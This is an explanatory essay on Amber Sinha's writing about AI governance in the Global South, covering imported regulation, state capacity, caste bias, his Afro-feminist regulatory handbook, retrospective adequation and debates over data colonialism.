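# Amber Sinha on the Global South in International AI Governance

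## Who is Amber Sinha, and what has he written about AI and the Global South?

Amber Sinha is an Indian lawyer and researcher who writes about how governments use and regulate digital technology. Since December 2025 he has run European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital rights groups. Earlier he led the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research non-profit in India. Much of his writing concerns India alone, but a few texts, some co-written, cover who sets the rules for artificial intelligence and how countries fare when both the technology and the rules come from abroad.

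Sinha sets out his position most fully in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026). He argues that regulation designed in rich countries rarely works well in emerging economies, where the state has less capacity and the problems are often more complex. In his view, the data economy favours the countries and companies that already dominate it, and unequal access to computing power has made this worse. He writes that India has talked for years of a "third way" of regulating technology, distinct from the American, European and Chinese ones, but has produced few concrete rules. He also argues that when India hosted the world's governments for an AI summit in February 2026, it pursued investment when it could have rallied other countries against the concentration of power in the data economy.

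### Career

Sinha studied law and humanities at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, according to the Mozilla Foundation. At the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), he ran programmes on privacy, identity, AI and free speech, and was executive director until June 2022, according to the OECD's page *Amber Sinha*. His book *The Networked Public* was published in 2019. India's Supreme Court and several government committees have cited his research. The CIS posts under his name from 2019 to 2022 cover digital identity, police use of sentiment analysis (software that infers mood or opinion from text or speech), sexist harassment online and India's draft data protection law. His interest in East Africa dates back to at least March 2020, when he wrote a post about Huduma Namba, Kenya's national digital identity programme.

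From 2022 to 2024 he was a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. His project there, *Knowing Without Seeing*, dealt with algorithms whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The project led to a standard he calls retrospective adequation, under which an opaque system must supply enough information for a human to check its conclusion independently afterwards. He has also been director of research at Pollicy, a Ugandan organisation that EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) describes as a feminist collective of technologists, data scientists, creatives and academics.

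His journalism appears mainly in Tech Policy Press, a non-profit American outlet on technology and democracy. He joined it as a fellow in late 2023 and became a part-time contributing editor in January 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Amber Sinha* also lists two advisory roles, one on the reference panel of the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together data protection authorities, and one in the OECD's expert network on AI.

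EDRi announced his appointment in May 2025 and expected him to start in the last quarter of the year. In the announcement, he said he wanted to "bring a global perspective to current European debates". He started in December, according to EDRi's (2026) review of 2025, and three managers ran the organisation between his predecessor's departure and his arrival.

Sinha's career has given him first-hand knowledge of India, East Africa and Brussels, to differing degrees. He says he has taken part in India's digital policy debates for a decade. He has published less from his experience in East Africa, mainly the Kenyan work and the handbook described below. Brussels is his most recent post, and he published his main article on the New Delhi summit within three months of starting there, so the article probably draws more on his years in India than on his present job.

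That job still matters to how one reads him, because EDRi is an advocacy network. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 60 member, affiliate and observer organisations, including Privacy International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 2025 the network lodged legal complaints against Meta and X, and it put up protest billboards across Brussels on the day the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's digital rules. EDRi's *Our Team* lists strategy, fundraising and public representation among the executive director's duties. When Sinha writes about deregulation, he is also the head of an organisation that campaigns against it. He published the 2026 article as a contributing editor of Tech Policy Press, and the author's note declares his EDRi post.

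### The texts

Most of what he has said on AI and the Global South is in four texts. They span less than six years and are of quite different kinds.

- A chapter of September 2020, written with co-authors, whose long title begins "Regulatory Interventions for Emerging Economies". It is policy research, and its subject is how states with limited means should regulate their own use of AI. The chapter belongs to a collection on AI in the Asia-Pacific region, announced in APRU's *AI for Social Good network releases new report* (2020). APRU is the Association of Pacific Rim Universities, and its partners were Google and ESCAP, the United Nations' economic commission for Asia and the Pacific.
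- A handbook of October 2023. Sinha and Zulfa (2023), in *Towards Afro-feminist AI*, wrote for African policymakers, civil society and industry, and offered them questions to ask before permitting a given use of AI. Bobina Zulfa is his only co-author; Neema Iyer reviewed the text.
- An article of 7 March 2025 in Tech Policy Press, under his name alone. Sinha (2025), in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, looked back at the Paris summit of the month before and guessed at what India would do with the next one.
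- The article of 18 February 2026 on the New Delhi summit, also in Tech Policy Press and also his alone. He wrote it while the summit was under way.

The two earlier texts, the chapter and the handbook, are connected. Sinha and Zulfa credit the 2020 research as a foundation of the handbook, and Sinha's Mozilla project for the idea of retrospective adequation. The handbook can therefore be read as adapting some of the chapter's thinking from Asia to Africa, though neither text should be credited entirely to Sinha. The two articles are short, pointed opinion pieces with little room for evidence, but they are the only two of the four texts in which every judgement is certainly his.

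Sinha is very critical of large technology companies, but Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funded the network that produced the 2020 collection. The network's first phase included eight research projects, according to UN ESCAP's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*. Nothing suggests that the funding shaped the chapter's conclusions.

Around these four lies a larger body of related writing. In early 2024 he wrote a three-part series for Mozilla on what administrative law, the law governing decisions by public bodies, can teach about making algorithms transparent. He contributed a chapter on caste and surveillance in India to the *Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*. Sinha's posts on Bluesky, a social network, point to several articles from 2025:

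- in March, on India's data protection law, whose makers in his view assume that systems designed to enhance privacy need only minimal regulation;
- in April, on technology policy as an instrument of power politics in the first hundred days of Donald Trump's second term;
- in July, on facial recognition, where he took the near absence of rules as a clue to how India would treat AI in general;
- in November, on public procurement of AI in Europe.

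The last of these moves from borrowed ideas going wrong in India to a warning for Europe. Sinha wrote that Europe, in its hurry to put AI into public services, risked repeating mistakes already made in digital identity and procurement. He has also written a paper on what the EU could learn from Indian innovations in data governance, which EDRi mentioned when it appointed him. His view is therefore less one-sided than the claim about ill-fitting Northern rules might suggest, because he thinks the North can also learn from the South and gives India some credit as a source of lessons.

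Since taking over at EDRi, he has had to focus on Europe. His foreword to the annual report, published in June 2026, is mostly about an EU that has entered what he calls "an era of deregulation". In one passage that touches on the wider theme, he writes that EDRi's strategy for 2025 to 2030 adopts a "decolonial lens" for the first time and stresses solidarity among digital rights groups worldwide. EDRi's members ratified that strategy in May 2025, months before he started, so it is better evidence of why the network wanted him than of any change he has made.

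### The terms

"Global South" means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The term is more political and economic than geographical. It includes India, which is wholly north of the equator, but not Australia. "Majority World" refers to the same countries and emphasizes that most people live there. Sinha used "Global South" in March 2025 and preferred "Majority World" by February 2026, with no evident change of meaning. Many would include China in this group, but when writing about AI, Sinha places it alongside the United States as one of the two powers whose digital infrastructure everyone else depends on.

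Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems that many public and private services can build on, typically for proving identity, making payments and exchanging data. Without it, each ministry or bank buys its own system from its own supplier, and the systems may not work together. Cámara and Schoemaker describe DPI as a move from these separate, vendor-specific products to common public ones, which is meant to make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers and give it more choice.

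India is the model's chief promoter, and its own version begins with Aadhaar, a biometric identity system. Aadhaar gives each enrolled resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, so that a bank or a welfare office can check people's identities. Other services build on that check. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented India's DPI as a success for 1.4 billion citizens, built on open and accessible technology, and said that India was ready to share its experience, according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Sinha accepts that DPI is central to India's standing abroad, but he discusses at length whether it can do everything India expects of it.

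### The summits

Both of his Tech Policy Press articles on the subject concern the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. Kumar (2025) gives both dates in *French-Indian tango over the future of AI*. Hingle (2025) wrote in *Five things to know about the Paris AI Action Summit* that both meetings emphasised safety, and that Bletchley in particular focused on long-term risks from AI.

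France renamed the summit the AI Action Summit, changed its agenda, and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. In *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry said that heads of state, companies, researchers, artists and civil society groups would attend. Hingle expected the talks to extend to governance, democracy, defence and the economy. India co-chaired the summit, and Modi announced there that India would host the next one.

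India in turn called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to techUK's *AI Impact Summit* (2026), a notice from the British technology industry's trade body, and was the first in the series held in a developing economy. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, reports delegations from more than 80 countries, about 20 heads of state and some 300,000 participants. Sinha saw the shift from "safety" to "action" as a deliberate turn away from regulation and towards promoting the technology, and he thought that turn was complete at the New Delhi summit.

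### The rules in Europe, America and Britain

The rich countries whose AI rules Sinha thinks work badly elsewhere do not agree on how to regulate AI. The European Union has a single binding statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as tools for hiring or policing, and puts much lighter duties on the rest. The EU has since begun to loosen it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that it presented as a simplification. Negotiators agreed the final text of the part on AI on 7 May 2026, according to Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with EDRi and others urging lawmakers to reject it. The changes had nevertheless become law by July, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) complained that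 they weaken the AI Act before its key safeguards fully apply. EDRi is Sinha's own organisation, and the Commission would dispute its judgement.

In the United States, much of the legislative activity has been in the states. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, analysed 210 AI bills in 42 states in 2025 and found legislators moving from broad frameworks to narrower rules, often about transparency. The federal government has pushed deregulation, both at home and in its dealings with other governments, but it does intervene when it sees a national interest. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced model for users outside the country (Hendrix, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*). Such an order may matter more than any statute to a government in Nairobi or New Delhi, because it determines who can use the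 technology. Meanwhile, pressure for federal safeguards has grown, and Trump faces a backlash over AI in Congress, according to a CNBC headline of 15 September 2026 listed in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

In 2023, Britain chose to have its existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields instead of writing one general AI law. That approach is closer to the United States' than to the European Union's. Britain and the United States also both refused to sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, as USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports.

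## Why does he think rules made in rich countries fit poorly elsewhere?

In his article on the New Delhi summit, Sinha claims in a single clause that Northern approaches "rarely translate effectively." He gives two reasons, weaker states and harder problems, but no example, and uses the claim to explain why an Indian "third way" would be worth having. Much of the reasoning behind the claim comes from earlier texts he wrote with others.

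### Capacity and complexity

A law that protects people in one country may do nothing in another that lacks officials able to enforce it. Suppose a law requires firms to assess the risks of an AI system before they sell it. Officials have to read the assessments, know enough about the technology to recognise a bad one, and have the power and money to act against the firm. Without such officials, a firm can file a worthless assessment and sell the system anyway.

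Sinha and Zulfa see this weakness in governments generally, saying they lack the full information, expertise and resources to regulate technologies that change so fast. Their only comment on Africa in particular is that regulating AI in its different economies "is not easy". They consider legislation the most enforceable form of regulation, but think it prevents only directly identifiable harms, and only when someone can produce evidence of the cause. Such evidence is hard to get when the algorithm is opaque, and harder for an office with no technical staff.

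People at a conference held by the project behind the 2020 chapter described similar problems. According to ESCAP's *AI for Social Good Summit Report* (2020), Punit Shukla of the World Economic Forum said that governments generally lack the capacity to understand a technology's long-term implications. Samar Verma of the Ford Foundation said that most governments in developing countries depend on private AI developers for their understanding of the issues, including regulation. These are impressions rather than measurements, but if Verma is right, a weak regulator has to rely on the firms it regulates to tell it what to look for.

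In the article, Sinha does not say why the regulatory problems of emerging economies are more complex, but the handbook suggests some possible reasons. One is incomplete data, because firms cannot follow a rule that requires them to test a system on representative records if no such records exist. Another is that ideas about rights differ. Sinha and Zulfa contrast the individualism of most thinking about rights with the African concept of Ubuntu, which stresses community, and note that the African Union encourages its members to prioritize collective privacy rights. Countries also differ in who suffers discrimination, and Sinha has written a chapter on this.

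### Caste

Rules against discrimination usually rely on a list of traits. A regulator who checks an algorithm for bias by race and sex may miss harm to Dalits, the castes long treated as untouchable. Sinha and Trikanad (2023), in *Linking caste and surveillance*, point out that race and socio-economic status are often the markers of oppression in most of the world, but caste and tribal identity remain the most important ones in India. They remain so even though India has a constitutional right to equality and reserves places in public jobs and education by caste.

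The chapter covers the colonial roots of the problem, which Michael Kwet, the volume's editor, summarises in his introduction. British officials classified whole tribes as criminal, on the theory that some people were genetically prone to crime, and could relocate them or put them in a "reformatory settlement". They issued passes to control people's movements, and local authorities could inspect their homes. Kwet recounts in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance* that police forces kept "historical sheets", which put people accused of crimes on surveillance lists.

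India repealed the Criminal Tribes Act, the 1871 law behind this system, in 1952. But the Act had developed alongside the modern Indian police, and the AI Now Institute argues that it became ingrained in the institution. Transnational Institute's *Settled Habits, New Tricks* describes how the colonial police could not control the whole population, so they concentrated on groups widely seen as criminal, a view that owed much to caste. Crime forecasts based on police records would therefore reflect whom the police have watched as well as who has offended. Requiring only that records be accurate would not solve this, because accurate records can still document biased policing.

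Hiring raises a similar problem. The India Forum (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which the economist Sukhadeo Thorat and the sociologist Paul Attewell sent more than 500 Indian companies applications that differed only in surname. Applicants with Dalit surnames got callbacks at about two thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames. An algorithm that learns from such decisions will tend to repeat them. Even if a company deletes the surname field, an address or school name may reveal much the same information.

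Regulators in America face the same problem with hidden clues to race. Foreign rule-makers lack the local knowledge of which groups to protect and which inputs identify them. That gap is real, but a country could partly close it by adding caste to an imported law and staffing the regulator with people who understand it. Sinha and Trikanad also do not favour home-grown rules as such in their chapter. In its subtitle, they blame India's own digital governance for legitimising caste discrimination.

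### The handbook's alternative

The 2023 handbook has no model law for African parliaments to pass. Instead, Sinha and Zulfa offer eleven questions about a proposed use of AI, whose answers should help a government choose how strictly to regulate it. The choice is between three forms of regulation:

- Legislation is binding, carries defined penalties and comes from the top down.
- Self-regulation means that companies or industry bodies write their own codes, with only "soft sanctions" for breaking them. It can reach harms that the law does not cover. But Sinha and Zulfa doubt that it can protect people when the state uses AI, and note that the ethical principles of Microsoft, Google and IBM do not explicitly follow legal standards.
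- Under co-regulation, the government sets the goals, industry sets the detailed standards, and the state supervises. The result may be binding.

One question is whether people can refuse to use the system. If a police force adopts predictive policing, which forecasts crimes or offenders, its officers have to use it, so Sinha and Zulfa want regular consultation with officers of all ranks. A farmer can usually ignore a crop forecast, so they think self-regulation will often be enough in that case, provided someone explains the pros and cons clearly.

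Another question is whether the system models human behaviour. Weather and crop models don't have to, but policing software does. Before using it, a police force would have to show that the modelling is proportionate to the aim of reducing crime and that no reasonable alternative exists. Other questions are whether the people affected by the system are very different from the people using it, and whether those affected are likely to include women or groups at risk.

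The most detailed guidance is about harm. Sinha and Zulfa sort uses by how likely and how severe the harm would be, and give a response for each combination.

| Likelihood of harm | Severity | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The state predicts behaviour, as in predictive policing or credit rating, from incomplete data and without a thorough impact assessment | Ban until someone has fixed the underlying problems |
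| Low | High | Flood or crop-price forecasts that rest on good data but could ruin people who rely on them if wrong | A state-run human rights impact assessment, with outside verification of compliance |
| High | Low | Pilots with unsettled data, methods or funding; traffic management | Strong means of redress, so that even one injured person can get compensation |
| Low | Low | Well-prepared systems that do not directly affect civil liberties or socio-economic rights | Possible light regulation, with strong industry codes if private firms are involved |

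If nobody can reasonably estimate the likelihood or severity of harm, the government should not deploy the system at all. This strict rule can itself cause harm. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI opportunities for governments across emerging economies*, which reports on a 2026 dialogue, warns that in overstretched public services the risk of not adopting AI is comparable to that of deploying it. A clinic with no doctor may be worse off waiting for certainty than using an imperfect tool. Sinha and Zulfa weigh the harms of using a system, but their table does not include the harms of going without it.

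The handbook builds on the 2020 chapter, but Sinha and Zulfa do not list what they took from it. The chapter's concern with the state's own use of AI certainly recurs. The handbook probably also shares the chapter's method of working through cases. Its own cases come from policing, lending and farming, and the chapter appears in the part of a collection from UN ESCAP and its partners devoted to "case based discussion". The Afro-feminist principles, which centre the perspectives of African women, are presumably additions.

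### Retrospective adequation

The last question in the handbook is whether a system can meet Sinha's standard of retrospective adequation. Some systems reach conclusions by steps that nobody can follow, even with full access to the code. Sinha and Zulfa require only that a human supervisor get enough information to judge the case by "analog modes of analysis", or ordinary human means. The developer does not have to explain the system's steps.

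Suppose a welfare office's software flags a family's claim as fraudulent. The office gives a supervisor the records the software analysed and an account of the model. The supervisor studies them as an official would have before the software existed, and decides whether they support the accusation. If they don't contain enough information for the supervisor to decide, the system does not meet the standard, however accurate it is on average.

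At Mozilla, Sinha first called the idea "post facto adequation". According to Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, he drew on standards of due process (the legal rules of fair procedure) and on experts in South Asia to put comprehension above "mere access to information". His project's title, *Knowing Without Seeing*, reverses that of *Seeing without knowing*, an article that lists ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. He may not have intended the reference, but his standard is one answer to that criticism because it does not require the supervisor to see how the machine works.

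In his 2024 series on administrative law, Sinha considered how much transparency to demand of algorithmic decisions. Public bodies have long delegated decisions to officials, and handing them to software is similar, so the law on official decisions can offer a guide. Most algorithmic decisions are made outside government, in fields such as finance, insurance and private health care, but he argued that the same principles could extend to them, according to Mozilla's summary of the series.

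The standard works best where a person could have made the decision unaided. It is much less useful when a model finds faint patterns across thousands of inputs, because no supervisor could check the result by reading the file. A government would then have to give up the system or weaken the standard. Supervisors also need training, time and the confidence to overrule a machine, which a state short of skilled staff will struggle to provide.

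### An example: credit scoring in Africa

Many people have no record of past borrowing, so banks cannot score them in the usual way. Some lenders use "alternative data" instead, such as phone use or mobile payments, which could help many people. The Centre for Internet & Society reported in 2019 that more than 80 per cent of people in India had no credit score, and that a start-up called Credit Vidya was scoring first-time borrowers for major banks. Sinha and Zulfa say lenders in Africa increasingly rely on such methods, and credit scoring is one of the cases they examine under several of their questions.

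Sinha and Zulfa expect lenders to adopt algorithmic scoring so widely that consumers have no other option, even though no law obliges borrowers to accept it. They think the state should consider regulating it for that reason. Algorithmic scoring also models human behaviour, since it estimates how likely a person is to repay. They would therefore require the industry to explain why an algorithm is more accurate than traditional scoring, and to fully disclose which data it uses and how it prepares them.

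The borrower has to live with the result of the lender's use of the score. In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa recommend the equality duty for policing and financial services. It requires public authorities to have "due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination and to advance equality of opportunity. In lending, the duty would bind a public regulator or a state bank more readily than a private company, so the regulator would have to turn it into rules for lenders.

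They rate both the likelihood and the severity of harm from credit rating as high, but their table and text give different advice. In the table, credit rating is among the uses to ban until someone has fixed the problems. In the text, they instead propose limits on the data that lenders may use, including proxies (inputs that stand in for a trait, as an address may for ethnicity). They also propose compulsory pilot projects and standard data practices, which a joint committee of government and industry would certify. For predictive policing, which they also rate high on both measures, they keep the ban in the text.

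A sympathetic reader can partly reconcile the handbook's advice. The table covers cases where the state is involved, the data are incomplete and nobody has done a thorough impact assessment, so it leaves out a careful private lender. A later diagram also softens the response to "Prohibition or restricted use". Still, a finance ministry could cite the handbook to justify either a ban or a supervised trial. A ban is relatively cheap to administer but shuts out borrowers who may have no other way to get a formal loan. A trial keeps such loans available but requires someone to judge the models.

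Financial regulators may not be ready for that. In *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, the newsletter rwatimes summarises a January 2025 World Bank paper, which found that financial technology firms in emerging and developing economies were generally ahead of the authorities in adopting AI, and that many supervisors were still testing their own tools.

Whether a lender could meet the standard of retrospective adequation would depend on the inputs it used. A loan officer can look at a year of mobile payments and judge whether the borrower could repay, but could do little with a score based on how quickly someone types. Applied strictly, the standard would push lenders towards evidence that a person can understand, though this might make their decisions less accurate.

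### Northern tools in an African handbook

Much of the handbook's own material comes from the North. The equality duty uses the wording of Britain's Equality Act 2010. For co-regulation, Sinha and Zulfa rely on the European Commission, which identifies four elements: public policy objectives, a link between state and private regulation, some discretion for the private side, and state supervision. The table's order, from bans to light rules, also resembles that of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The main difference is that Sinha and Zulfa have the regulator judge each use by its likely harm and refuse any use it cannot assess.

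This borrowing narrows Sinha's claim without refuting it, since he wrote that Northern approaches "rarely" translate, and a country can take a tool without taking the whole law. It also brings the problem he identified in the caste chapter. Sinha and Zulfa's list of the traits that an equality duty usually covers includes age, disability, gender, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but not caste, ethnicity or language. Elsewhere they mention rural and linguistic groups among those whom AI may harm. An African legislator who copied the shorter list would reproduce the mismatch Sinha warns against.

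The greater difficulty is capacity, because a state-run human rights impact assessment needs officials who can conduct one, and co-regulation needs a government able to stand up to industry. If emerging economies lack these, the handbook's more demanding responses will fail there for the same reason as an imported statute. The handbook's best defence is its rule on uncertainty, which lets a regulator refuse any system whose risks are unclear. The regulator need not prove harm, so in practice the developer has to supply the evidence. That suits a weak state better than a law that requires officials to investigate first, although someone still has to notice when a ministry or a company ignores the refusal.

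### How ambitious AI policies have fared

The most direct recent evidence comes from Chowdhury and Das (2026), two former Bangladeshi civil servants now at the University of Melbourne. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* describes a national AI policy that Bangladesh released in early 2026. The policy provides for seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. They say it reads like something from Brussels. Yet major government databases in Bangladesh cannot exchange data. They write that "you cannot run an impact assessment without staff who know how," and they expect the country's proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government, most with no background in machine learning.

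They found similar gaps elsewhere. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the planned Responsible AI Office did not yet exist. Rwanda approved an AI policy in April 2023 at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years, but had raised $1.2 million of that by the end of the year. Rwanda's AI office had not opened either. Indonesia called for an AI ethics council in 2020 and still had none. They also cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries and puts middle-income countries more than 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in the ability to implement AI regulation.

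This evidence supports the point about capacity well, but it is weaker on the point about Northern rules. Most of the examples are strategies and policies, not laws in force. Indonesia's dates from before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it cannot be a copy of the Act. An office that never opened shows that a government promised more than it could pay for or staff, which might also have happened with a wholly home-grown plan. The EU has had trouble too. According to Chowdhury and Das, only eight of its 27 members had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. The difference between North and South here is one of degree, though a large one.

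Their account of who helps write the policies is more troubling for the handbook. Citing the journal Just Security, they report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy. The strategy followed a Google report that recommended moving to cloud services first, which would benefit Google's cloud business. Under co-regulation, industry sets standards and the state supervises. That supervision may be nominal where the state is poor and the company pays for the drafting.

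Chowdhury and Das want poor countries to start with four things rather than wait: government databases that work together, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before AI arrives, and a focus on two or three sectors. Rwanda has done part of this by concentrating on problems such as health care and farming. The share of its people online also rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024. Chowdhury and Das's approach is close to Sinha and Zulfa's in fitting rules to particular uses, but it puts building the state before choosing the rules.

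### Adapting rules from elsewhere

Others think that rules made in rich countries can work elsewhere if governments adjust them. UNESCO's *Governing AI* (2026) offers lawmakers nine regulatory approaches, from light to strict, to adapt and combine. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* sets out five steps, from defining objectives to continuous learning. By its own account these mirror established practice, but it adds advice on applying them in the Global South. The institute's *Delivering AI Impact* advises leaders to build foundations such as reliable power and data systems before regulating technologies that nobody has yet deployed, but still favours early, proportionate rules. CeRAI's *AI Governance In South Asia* (2026), written by researchers in the region, includes "Learning from Advanced Economies" among the priorities that South Asian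 countries share.

*Plural Pragmatism* (2026), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, gives this view a theoretical basis. It argues that different institutions can do the same job, which it calls "functional equivalence". To reduce bias, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, uses voluntary standards and notices to users. On this account, a poor country can share the EU's aim without copying its law. The study agrees with Sinha about the form of rules but is more hopeful about their substance. It would be a stronger reply to him if it proved that voluntary standards protect people as well as enforceable ones, which Sinha and Zulfa doubt.

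The idea that European rules fit badly elsewhere can also lead to a conclusion Sinha rejects. ECIPE (2024), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the EU legislated because of its own structural weaknesses, above all the lack of a supranational constitution to protect citizens from AI-based surveillance by member states. This description is questionable, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has been legally binding since 2009. ECIPE also argues that India's existing laws on competition, corporate liability, free speech and public order already cover AI, so India may need no special rules. Sinha, by contrast, wants India to write better rules of its own and criticises its present AI guidelines as far too light.

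## What does he mean by data colonialism, and has India found an answer?

Even when a country's rules suit it well, the profits from its people's data may go abroad. Critics call this data colonialism, arguing that firms take data from people as colonial powers took land and resources. Sinha uses the term sparingly. In the 2023 handbook, he and Zulfa attribute the accusation to others. His 2026 article on the New Delhi summit mentions "extractive players" and inequality, but never colonialism. He still draws on the complaint behind the term when he discusses the data economy and India's attempts to change it.

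### The charge

The theory comes from two communication scholars, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose work the handbook cites. *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) defines it as the predatory extraction of historical colonialism combined with computing's methods of quantification. They mean the term literally. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) argues that the colonial seizure of land, labour and resources made industrial capitalism possible. In their view, turning people's lives into data for profit is a new seizure on the same scale, and could lead to a new stage of capitalism. Data colonialism can happen in rich countries too, but they expect it to do most harm where it overlaps with the legacy of the old empires.

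Sinha and Zulfa are more concerned with who gets the money. They call the data economy "inherently exploitative" because the people who supply data lose control of it while others profit. They report that several commentators, particularly in the Global South, think an excessive focus on consent has favoured American technology companies. The reasoning is that if the law requires only each user's consent, a company that has obtained it from a hundred million users owes nothing more to them or their countries.

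The handbook also covers the workers who label the examples from which an AI system learns, for instance by marking which passages of text are violent. Sinha and Zulfa write that these "ghost" workers are often in the Global South, that their work is informal and short-term, and that companies play down the workers' role to preserve the impression that automation is seamless. They cite a *Time* report of January 2023 that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, adds that the resulting model was unlikely to be proficient in those workers' own languages. Sinha and Zulfa want regulation to protect such workers but propose no specific wage or standard.

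Chinese firms face the charge of data colonialism too. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, list "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's AI risks and see something of a digital land grab by both the United States and China. One of their examples is Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. But they also list the scarcity of computing power as a risk, which new data centres would relieve. An African government may therefore have to choose between having too little computing power and depending on whoever supplies it.

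### Stewards instead of individual consent

Sinha and Zulfa propose data stewardship, in which an organisation makes decisions about data on behalf of the people the data comes from. They want these organisations to put individuals and communities ahead of the state and corporations. They also want Africa to draw on its traditional forms of collective bargaining, but they leave the design of the organisations open.

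Suppose ten thousand farmers use a free app that records their soil, crops and yields. Under individual consent, each farmer accepts the company's terms or goes without the app. If one farmer refuses, the company can learn nearly as much from the other 9,999. If the farmers' cooperative acts as steward, the company has to negotiate with it for all the records together. The cooperative could ask for a share of the revenue or forbid the company from selling the records to insurers, and it could withdraw everyone's records if the company broke the agreement.

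A steward could also deal with harms to groups. In *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, Mishra and Agarwal (2026) point out that companies and governments can use anonymised records to profile people by ethnicity, religion or political affiliation without identifying any individual. In the farming example, an insurer could raise prices for a whole district, including for farmers who never installed the app. Individual consent would not protect those farmers, because nobody would need to ask them for it.

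Stewardship has its own difficulties. The cooperative's officers might favour the larger farms or themselves, and a company that dislikes the terms can go to the next district. Bargaining works only if the steward controls something the company cannot easily get elsewhere. Sinha and Zulfa also still rely on consent. In one of their hypothetical cases, a travel chatbot secretly detects customers' emotions and passes the results to the businesses that use it. Their remedies include an updated privacy notice, so that customers can choose whether to accept this.

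### Is "colonialism" the right word?

The most obvious objection is that technology companies do not conquer or enslave the people whose data they collect. The critics Segura and Waisbord prefer the term "data extractivism" for this reason. Couldry and Mejias concede the difference but reply that colonial methods always varied, and that law and "scientific" record-keeping gradually replaced some of the force. They see the core of colonialism as a few people's claim to the world's resources, presented as universal reason. This answers the objection, but the definition is so broad that it could cover much of ordinary capitalism.

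Other critics object that one theory cannot describe countries as different as Brazil and India. Couldry and Mejias agree that data collection works differently from place to place and that resistance to it has to be local. But they think a general theory is still needed because the companies' ambitions are global.

The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that the comparison gets empires wrong, because they seldom ruled by plunder alone. They also worked through local middlemen, called compradors, and traded goods that local people wanted. App users likewise get real pleasure and convenience, and more than half of Americans have money in big technology companies, often through their pensions. Slobodian says this last point is about the Global North. A data labeller in Nairobi is unlikely to share in those profits through an American pension, so in this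 respect his objection strengthens the complaint about who profits. His point about middlemen matters more for India, because it points to the domestic companies and officials who gain from the present arrangement.

Arun is sympathetic to the theory but thinks that talk of extraction misleads, because data, unlike oil, does not exist until somebody decides what to record and which categories to put people in. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. Her argument fits Sinha's work on caste, where much depends on which groups a dataset recognises. Arun also warns against assuming that law always protects users, since contract and trade secret law let companies keep exclusive control of the data they collect.

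Couldry and Mejias credit Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, with the warning that talk of data colonialism can also treat formerly colonised countries as helpless. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, partly answers this by showing that digital rights activists from the Global South helped develop the critique. But academic work on it still comes mostly from the Global North, where researchers led 36 of the 51 studies that García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed in *Colonialismo digital*.

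Their review, published in July 2026, separates three uses of "digital colonialism". It recommends "data extractivism" for work that only draws a parallel between taking resources and taking data, and suggests "digital coloniality" for work that describes a new colonial order centred on technology companies. It would keep "colonialism" for work that traces present domination back to historical colonial rule. Sinha and Zulfa could adopt any of these terms without changing their proposals, because low pay for data labellers and weak bargaining power for users are problems whether or not they resemble British rule in India.

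### The layers of inequality

By 2026 Sinha had made the complaint more precise by describing four inequalities in the data economy: between the Global North and the Majority World, between large technology companies and smaller ones, between corporations and consumers, and between the state and its citizens. A handful of companies and countries control most of the computing power needed to build AI, which makes all four worse. He argues that a democratic vision of AI would have to address each inequality.

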